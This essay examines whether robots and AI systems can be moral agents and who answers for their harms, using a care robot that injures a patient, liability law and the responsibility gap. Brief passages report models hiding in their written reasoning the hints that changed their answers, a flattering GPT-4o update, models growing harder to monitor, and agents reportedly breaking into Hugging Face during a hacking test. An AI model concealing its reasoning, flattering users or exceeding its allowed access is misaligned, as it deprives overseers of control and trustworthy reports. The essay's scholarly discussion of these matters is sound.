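In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defined moral agency without raising questions about minds. They defined an agent as interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings act on each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without an immediate prompt from outside; and adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. In their view, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

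A hospital cart that chooses its own route is interactive, and it is also autonomous if it sets off by itself when its battery is full. It is probably adaptable if it learns from its delays which corridors to avoid in the morning, but it is not adaptable if it only looks up travel times on a fixed map. A cart with all three properties would be a moral agent once it can knock over a patient.

Floridi and Sanders added that all this depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. A nurse sees a cart whose behaviour changes with experience, while an engineer who can read the program sees a fixed rule for updating numbers, and at that level the cart does not adapt. Floridi and Sanders thought the appropriate level should depend on the purpose of the inquiry.

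In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders separate accountability, which means being the source of a good or bad effect, from responsibility, which requires intentions and similar mental states. In their view, people can modify, disconnect or delete an accountable machine without claiming that it meant harm.

This is practical, but the definition includes too much. A population of influenza viruses interacts with its hosts, changes without any immediate prompt, adapts to our immune systems and causes great suffering. It seems to meet all the conditions, yet nobody thinks it does wrong. Floridi and Sanders could accept that it is a moral agent and say that the term only means an adaptive source of good or evil. But then they and Sturma are mostly discussing different things, since he wanted to know who can have duties.

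Misselhorn's position lies between the two. She places animals, humans, groups and some artificial systems on a scale with two dimensions, intelligence and autonomy. She uses "autonomy" to mean working without outside intervention, so a robot vacuum cleaner has some. Her main example of an artificial agent is a chess program, which picks out the relevant information, determines which moves are allowed and selects the most promising one.

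Misselhorn rejects the objection that the programmers make the decisions. She argues that they could not have chosen the move, because the program plays far better than they do. The code does determine what the program does, but she points out that in a deterministic world the laws of nature would likewise fix our behaviour.

Misselhorn calls an artificial agent a moral agent in a functional sense when it processes morally relevant information as such and applies a fitting norm. She compares this with Kant's merchant, who charges fair prices, as duty requires, but only because it is good for business. A functional moral agent does better than the merchant because the moral features of the situation cause its response. It is still not a full moral agent, which would need consciousness, intentionality and the capacity for critical reflection. Misselhorn thinks agency without responsibility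 is the central mark of AI systems.

She illustrates the difference with a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. If humanity died out and the chatbot kept running, it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its screen. The last living human would still be a moral agent. The example works well for a chatbot, which depends on people reading its words, but less well for a rescue robot that pulls animals out of a flood, since the animals are safe whether or not anyone interprets what happened.

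Loh describes a similar scale by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Its lowest stage, operational morality, covers machines that their designers and users fully control. Machines with functional morality can assess moral challenges themselves to some degree. Loh counts Cog, the MIT torso that had disappointed Christaller, as a very weak case of functional morality. After several attempts, Cog began to push a toy car only from the front or back, because the car did not move when pushed from the side. It is hard to see anything moral in what Cog learned.

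Graded accounts are more useful than a simple yes or no for describing what machines do. But they do not refute Sturma, because placing abilities on a scale does not establish whether machines can reach the top of it. Loh herself finds it hard to imagine a functional equivalent of second-order wishes, and Frühbauer (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz, Autonomie und Verantwortung*, insists that a system programmed to make certain decisions is not acting morally in the genuine sense, even if those decisions have moral consequences.

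### Language models that give reasons

Language models can now discuss their reasons in some depth, which no machine could do when Sturma wrote his essay. Suppose a woman asks one whether she should tell her father that his dog has died. The model advises her to tell him, because he has a right to know. She explains that he has dementia, forgets the news each time and grieves again whenever he hears it. The model withdraws its advice and says that honesty matters less when he cannot retain the truth and it brings him only repeated pain.

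Judged by this conversation alone, the model does much of what Sturma required. It states a general principle, recognises a relevant difference and revises its judgment. The philosopher Matthias Rath, whom Seng quotes, wrote in 2019 that an ethical machine would have to understand rules as well as follow them, by placing them in a larger context of meaning. He thought even flexible programming of rules could not yet achieve this. A language model's abilities do not come from a list of moral rules, and it can explain at length why a rule has exceptions.

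In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take such behaviour at face value and conclude that advanced language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense. They observe that language models answer questions and make suggestions, and argue that answering a question normally involves knowing something, knowing involves believing, and acting involves intending. They reject the reply that a model is "just" predicting the next word, because a true description of how something works at a low level doesn't show what it cannot do at a higher one.

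In *Philosophical Reflections on AI Responsibility*, Staudacher and Nida-Rümelin argue that responsibility requires a certain degree of reason, freedom and autonomy, which they do not expect even complex AI systems to reach in the foreseeable future. Kenneth Einar Himma, whose work Seng discusses, argues that moral agency requires consciousness, by which he means the capacity for inner experience, such as feeling pain. Seng is less certain that consciousness matters here. She thinks ethical reflection needs a certain alertness to changing situations, but probably not self-awareness.

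Experimental evidence also suggests that a model's stated reasons should not be taken at face value, because they often leave out something that affected its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent.

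This is a problem for anyone who infers from a model's explanations that it acts for reasons. It isn't decisive, because people also give reasons that did not move them, and we still regard them as able to act for reasons. A better test is to vary the objection. If the model changes its advice when it is told about the dementia but not when the woman merely says "I disagree", it is responding to the content of what she says. If it changes its advice both times, it is responding to pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. A trained tendency to please is perhaps the closest thing a language model has to an inclination, and a model that keeps its advice despite this tendency when the facts require it is, at least outwardly, stepping back from an inclination.

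Cappelen and Dever could accept Sturma's account of autonomy and still disagree with him about language models. The disagreement is about his third premise, that machines handle symbols without understanding them or referring to themselves.

Sturma's argument about understanding looks weaker than it did in 2003, partly because of the source he draws on. Sellars, who coined the phrase "space of reasons", explained the meaning of a word by its role. Someone grasps "red" if she says it when she sees red things, draws the right conclusions from it and acts accordingly, for instance by stopping at a red light. A language model that works only with text can draw many of the right conclusions, but it cannot see red things or stop at a light. Connecting it to cameras and motors would supply much of what is missing. On this view of meaning, it is hard to defend a sharp line between syntactic moves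 and real understanding. Someone who agrees with Searle will reject this view, but then needs another account of what understanding adds.

The part about self-reference is stronger. A model can use the word "I" correctly and describe its own limits, but a person in Sturma's sense does more. Sturma took from Locke the idea that a person leads a life over time and has an immediate interest, or "concern", in how it will go for her later. Someone who makes a promise on Monday and breaks it can be ashamed on Friday, when a language model may have no access to what it said on Monday. Developers can give it a memory, but storing a record of a promise is not the same as caring whether one kept it. Blame is partly an appeal to that care, so a model without it would be a poor candidate for blame even if it understood every word.

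## Who is responsible for what a robot does

If machines cannot be moral agents, either people answer for the harm robots do or nobody does. "Robotik" argues that people should, and its second recommendation proposes the conditions under which they could. Decker quoted the recommendation in full in his 2017 talk but gave no page number.

### The second recommendation

The recommendation is first that people should *grundsätzlich* keep the competence to set ends, meaning the authority to decide what a robot is for. In everyday German, *grundsätzlich* means "as a matter of principle", but German lawyers use it for rules that allow exceptions, so it is unclear how strict the recommendation was meant to be.

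Decker (2022) gave a practical reason for the rule in *Robotik in allen Lebenslagen?*. A robot with ends of its own would sometimes refuse its services, as Wiegerling also noted. The eight also had a moral reason, as they linked the competence to set ends with a "ban on instrumentalisation", which goes back to Kant's rule that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. A passenger also uses a taxi driver as a means, but not merely as a means, because the driver has agreed to the trip and earns money from it.

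The eight wanted this ban to shape the "decision hierarchies", presumably the order in which people and programs can overrule one another. Suppose a hospital's scheduling program sends a robot to wash patients at five in the morning because the corridors are empty then. If a patient cannot overrule the program, the hospital is treating him as just another item to schedule.

Decker discussed a harder case in his chapter for Gless and Seelmann, *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht*: a prosthetic hand that will not break glass. This is welcome when the wearer wants to smash a bus shelter, but not when he needs to escape from a bus through the window. The recommendation seems to require that the wearer can overrule the hand in both cases. Some wearers would then break bus shelters, but that is acceptable because we can blame them for the damage, whereas we could not blame the hand for trapping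 someone in a bus.

People can take responsibility for how robots function only if the robots are controllable, which means transparent, predictable and open to influence. Decker's chapter illustrates transparency with a robot hand. If engineers program the hand with if-then rules, they can look up that it closed because the sensors in the thumb and index finger both detected contact. If the hand runs on a neural network, even an expert finds only the numerical weights from training.

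A robot can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A program that rolls a virtual die may be fully transparent, yet nobody can predict the roll. A passenger can predict a train's movements from its timetable but can't influence them. "Robotik" calls for all three conditions and adds that much depends on the design of the interface and the program.

The last clauses are about consent. Whenever a robot has room to make its own decisions, the people affected should know about it and agree, expressly or tacitly. Their refusal should count as a veto, especially in medical treatment and care.

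Tacit consent is the weakest part of the recommendation. A self-driving taxi can make some decisions itself, and it affects every pedestrian on its route. Nobody can ask them all, so using the pavement would have to count as consent. But people have to use the pavement, and consent they cannot withhold means very little. The rule makes more sense in a hospital, where a nurse can ask the patient and do the task herself if he says no. Even there, silence is poor evidence of consent from someone who is confused or afraid of being a nuisance.

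Misselhorn (2019), in *Roboterethik*, agreed that everyone should be free to choose whether a machine cares for them. She thought care robots were suitable only for people who need physical help but can still make basic decisions about their lives. This would exclude many people with dementia, for whom engineers have designed quite a few care robots.

### A care robot injures a patient

In a hypothetical case, a robot helps patients out of bed on a rehabilitation ward. It chooses its own speed within limits set by the maker and learns from earlier lifts. Its faster lifts have gone well for three weeks, so it now works near the upper limit. One morning it lifts Mr Keller, who is 81 and has low blood pressure. He gets dizzy, slips and breaks his hip.

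The maker chose to let the robot learn its speed, set the upper limit, and defined what counted as a good lift, though it did not choose this particular lift and could not have predicted it. Anyone who builds a lifting machine for old people should expect some of them to get dizzy. If the limit was too high for frail patients, the maker is to blame, even though it did not know of Mr Keller. Loh (2018), in *Verantwortung und Roboterethik*, similarly describes the designers, and possibly the users, as keeping moral competence wherever people treat robots as tools.

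The operator is the hospital, which chose the robot, the patients and the number of staff, and decided how to check what the robot had learned. If it had used Decker's method of testing new behaviour at the next service, someone would have had to approve the faster lifts. Decker saw a difficulty with this, because the technician who services the robot cannot judge whether a lift suits a frail man, and the nurse who can judge that doesn't understand what has changed in the network. The hospital would need both, and would also have to check that the robot had not unlearned anything useful. A hospital that skipped these checks to save money would deserve much of the blame.

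Whether the nurse is to blame depends largely on the study's three conditions: whether she knew the robot had become faster, whether she could expect it to lift Mr Keller at that speed, and whether she could stop it in time. If the robot had a stop button but she was watching three other lifts, she had no practical influence over it.

Misselhorn explains this problem using a distinction from military technology. A person is "in the loop" if she makes every decision herself, "on the loop" if the machine acts while she watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if she can no longer intervene. Our nurse is on the loop. Misselhorn doubts that people can stay attentive for hours and then react within seconds, and points out that they often depend on the machine's own data to judge whether it is making a mistake. She also thinks it is unfair to make users take full responsibility by pressing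 a button when the programmers had more influence over what the machine does.

Decker also describes a social pressure in his 2022 essay. When a program reads X-rays better than doctors, a doctor who disagrees with it has to justify herself, while one who follows it does not. Decker calls this a creeping reversal of the burden of proof and asks whether the doctor can still bear full responsibility for the decision. A nurse who slows down a robot with a good record would be in the same position. If her hospital wants her to answer for the robot, it has to let her stop it without having to justify herself.

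Mr Keller may have agreed to the robot, but this doesn't make him responsible for his fall. He accepted a machine he believed to be reasonably safe, which is different from accepting a speed limit that was too high and that nobody had told him about. If the hospital had used the robot after he refused, the hospital would have wronged him even if the lift had gone perfectly.

### Who pays

Legal liability is separate from moral blame, because a court can order a company to pay for harm without finding that anyone behaved badly. German criminal law is closer to moral blame. According to Gless's chapter in the volume she edited with Seelmann, punishment requires personal guilt, based on a breach of a duty of care. A driver who has legally handed over the steering must still check that the car works properly, but is not guilty if it fails and there is no time to react. By the same reasoning,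 a court should probably not convict the nurse if the fall took half a second.

The study's best-known contribution on liability is its proposal for a "black box" that records what a robot does. In his chapter, Decker lists the eight among several authors who had proposed one. In Mr Keller's case, the recording would show how fast the lift was and when the robot had started to lift faster. It would not explain why the network selected that speed, but a court may not need to know this. Decker does not mention there whether the study's legal chapter also proposed new rules on who should pay.

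Ten years after the study, Decker, Dillmann and colleagues (2011), in *Service robotics*, still treated responsibility for a robot's actions as an open question. They asked whether running a service robot should count as a generally dangerous activity, with liability as strict as for genetic engineering or nuclear power. Overly strict rules could stop companies from making such robots, while under lax rules every defect would make people distrust the robots more.

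Hanisch, in *Haftungskonzepte für Roboter*, proposed that the operator should be liable first and could then recover money from others, with the maker's product liability unchanged. The operator trains the robot, has access to its memory and knows exactly how it is used. Mr Keller would then only have to deal with the hospital. Zech, in Gless and Seelmann's volume, saw no immediate need for new strict liability, except perhaps for self-driving vehicles. For a future with robots everywhere, he suggested making either the makers or the users strictly liable, with compulsory insurance for users, or replacing liability with accident insurance.

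German medical law already has a rule close to the study's idea of controllability. Under section 630h of the Civil Code, courts presume that the hospital made a mistake if a patient suffers harm from a general treatment risk that the hospital could fully control. This helps patients injured by ordinary machines. But a hospital might argue that nobody can fully control a robot that learns, and the patient could then lose the presumption. Janal's chapter in the same volume describes a similar effect in France, where courts might be more willing than those in neighbouring countries to release an operator from liability if the operator could not control an autonomous robot. If lack of control reduces liability, a company has less reason to keep control. A sensible law would instead make those who give up control liable for the resulting harm.

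The EU Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, partly does this. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The maker of a defective product is liable without fault, and software now expressly counts as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court has to consider any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. The preamble says that a maker who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

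Mr Keller would still have to show that the robot was defective, that he was injured and that the defect caused the injury. The directive makes this easier by letting a court order the maker to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and Mr Keller has shown that the defect or the link is likely. In many countries the maker can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the science of the time. This defence should not help much here, since doctors have long known that standing up quickly makes old people dizzy.

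Claims against the hospital depend mostly on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The responsibility gap

Compensation does not settle whether anyone was morally responsible. The study's argument about this has a simple form:

1. People can be responsible for what a robot does only if they can control it.
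2. Wherever robots are in use, people ought to be responsible for what they do.
3. Robots must therefore stay controllable.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias also tied responsibility to control in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), but was more pessimistic. He argued that makers and operators cannot sufficiently control learning machines, because the machines change their behaviour after they leave the factory and often store what they have learned in a form nobody can read. He concluded that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm these machines cause, and called this the responsibility gap. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) also examined the limits on predicting and explaining what learning robots do, and discussed moral responsibility and liability given these limits.

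The two arguments are compatible, and someone who agrees with both would conclude that we ought not to use such machines. Matthias thought this option unrealistic, since society would not give up machines that were already so useful. His prediction that people would ignore the study's demand has held up well.

The Local's *Do robot lawyers dream of electric briefs?* (2012) reported that he went further in 2008 and proposed a criminal law for robots, saying that robots would one day answer for their own actions, like a teenager leaving home. The lawyer Eric Hilgendorf dismissed such discussions, but had considered whether autonomous machines should have to carry liability insurance. Insurance is the better idea because it pays the victim, whereas punishing a robot would achieve nothing unless the robot cared about being punished.

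In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow illustrated the gap with an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a group of enemy soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army about the risk, or the commanding officer if the machine chose its own targets. The machine could not be punished either, because it cannot suffer. Since a just war requires that someone be responsible for deaths, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. The study's reasoning is close to this, but it calls for control instead of a ban. Misselhorn credits Sparrow with the term "responsibility gap", but Matthias had used it three years earlier.

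According to Misselhorn, people are responsible for an action if they acted of their own free will, the action would not have happened without them, they intended or at least accepted the result, and they knew or could reasonably have found out what would follow. In her summary of Sparrow, a responsibility gap arises when nobody programmed the machine to break the rules, nobody could foresee that it would, and nobody could stop it once it had started.

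The word "foresee" is ambiguous here. The hospital could foresee that a robot which kept getting faster would eventually make a patient fall, though it could not foresee that Mr Keller would fall on a Tuesday morning. People already take responsibility for things they cannot predict in detail. If a dog owner lets an aggressive dog run around a playground, people hold her responsible when it bites someone, even if she couldn't have known whom it would bite.

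The study's first premise is therefore true only if "control" includes deciding whether, where and within what limits people use a robot. Makers and operators usually have this kind of control, even over learning machines. If "control" means being able to predict and steer every movement, the premise is false, and both the study's argument and Matthias's fail.

Other philosophers have challenged the idea of a gap more directly. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argued that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of technology. We can ask a hospital director to explain the fall and change the procedure even if she did nothing wrong. Tigard is right about this, but Matthias could reply that he was writing about blame, and that an explanation from someone who is not to blame doesn't close the gap.

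Peter Königs was more careful in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022). He argued that those who worry about gaps have not made clear when they occur or why they would be so bad. This seems the stronger reply. Suppose the maker had tested the robot thoroughly, the hospital had checked every change, the nurse had paid attention and Mr Keller still fell. Nobody would be to blame, just as nobody is to blame for the accident when a patient faints while a careful nurse is lifting him. As long as someone looks after Mr Keller, pays for his treatment and finds out what went wrong, it is hard to see what having someone to blame would add.

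Sparrow's case is harder to dismiss in this way, because killing prisoners isn't an ordinary accident. But an army that sends out a weapon knowing it may do this can be blamed for accepting the risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. The study's conditions are useful here mainly before the harm happens, as a reason not to release a machine whose dangers nobody can limit, and they don't excuse those who release it.

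### Control in 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, turns part of the study's demand into a legal duty. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. These rules cover transparency and influence fairly well, but for predictability the Act has only general requirements of accuracy and robustness. It also does not give patients the general veto that "Robotik" called for in 2001.

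For uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025, they start by 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 at the latest. If Mr Keller's robot counts as a medical device, its maker could be strictly liable for defects for almost twenty months before the Act requires it to provide for human oversight. The risk of having to pay damages may persuade some makers to provide for oversight sooner.

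In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most capable AI models are becoming harder to oversee. The 2001 study's rule would require developers to restrict what these models may do until oversight catches up. But competition encourages developers to loosen restrictions, because a model that needs less supervision is cheaper to use.

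A court may soon have to decide how far a company's lack of control over its AI excuses it from responsibility. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

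As in the argument about the dog in the playground, California needs to show only that an attack of this kind was likely enough that OpenAI should have taken better precautions. It does not need to show that the company could predict which agent would do what. If the court accepts this argument, developers will find it harder to defend themselves by saying they did not expect what their agents did. If it does not, companies that understand their systems poorly may be better protected than those that study them closely.

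Even a victory for California would not settle who inside the company was morally responsible. Gless and Seelmann mention a legal principle that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. The principle is reasonable for a junior engineer who wrote one part of the test, but much less convincing for the managers who decided how to divide the work and whether the test was safe to run.
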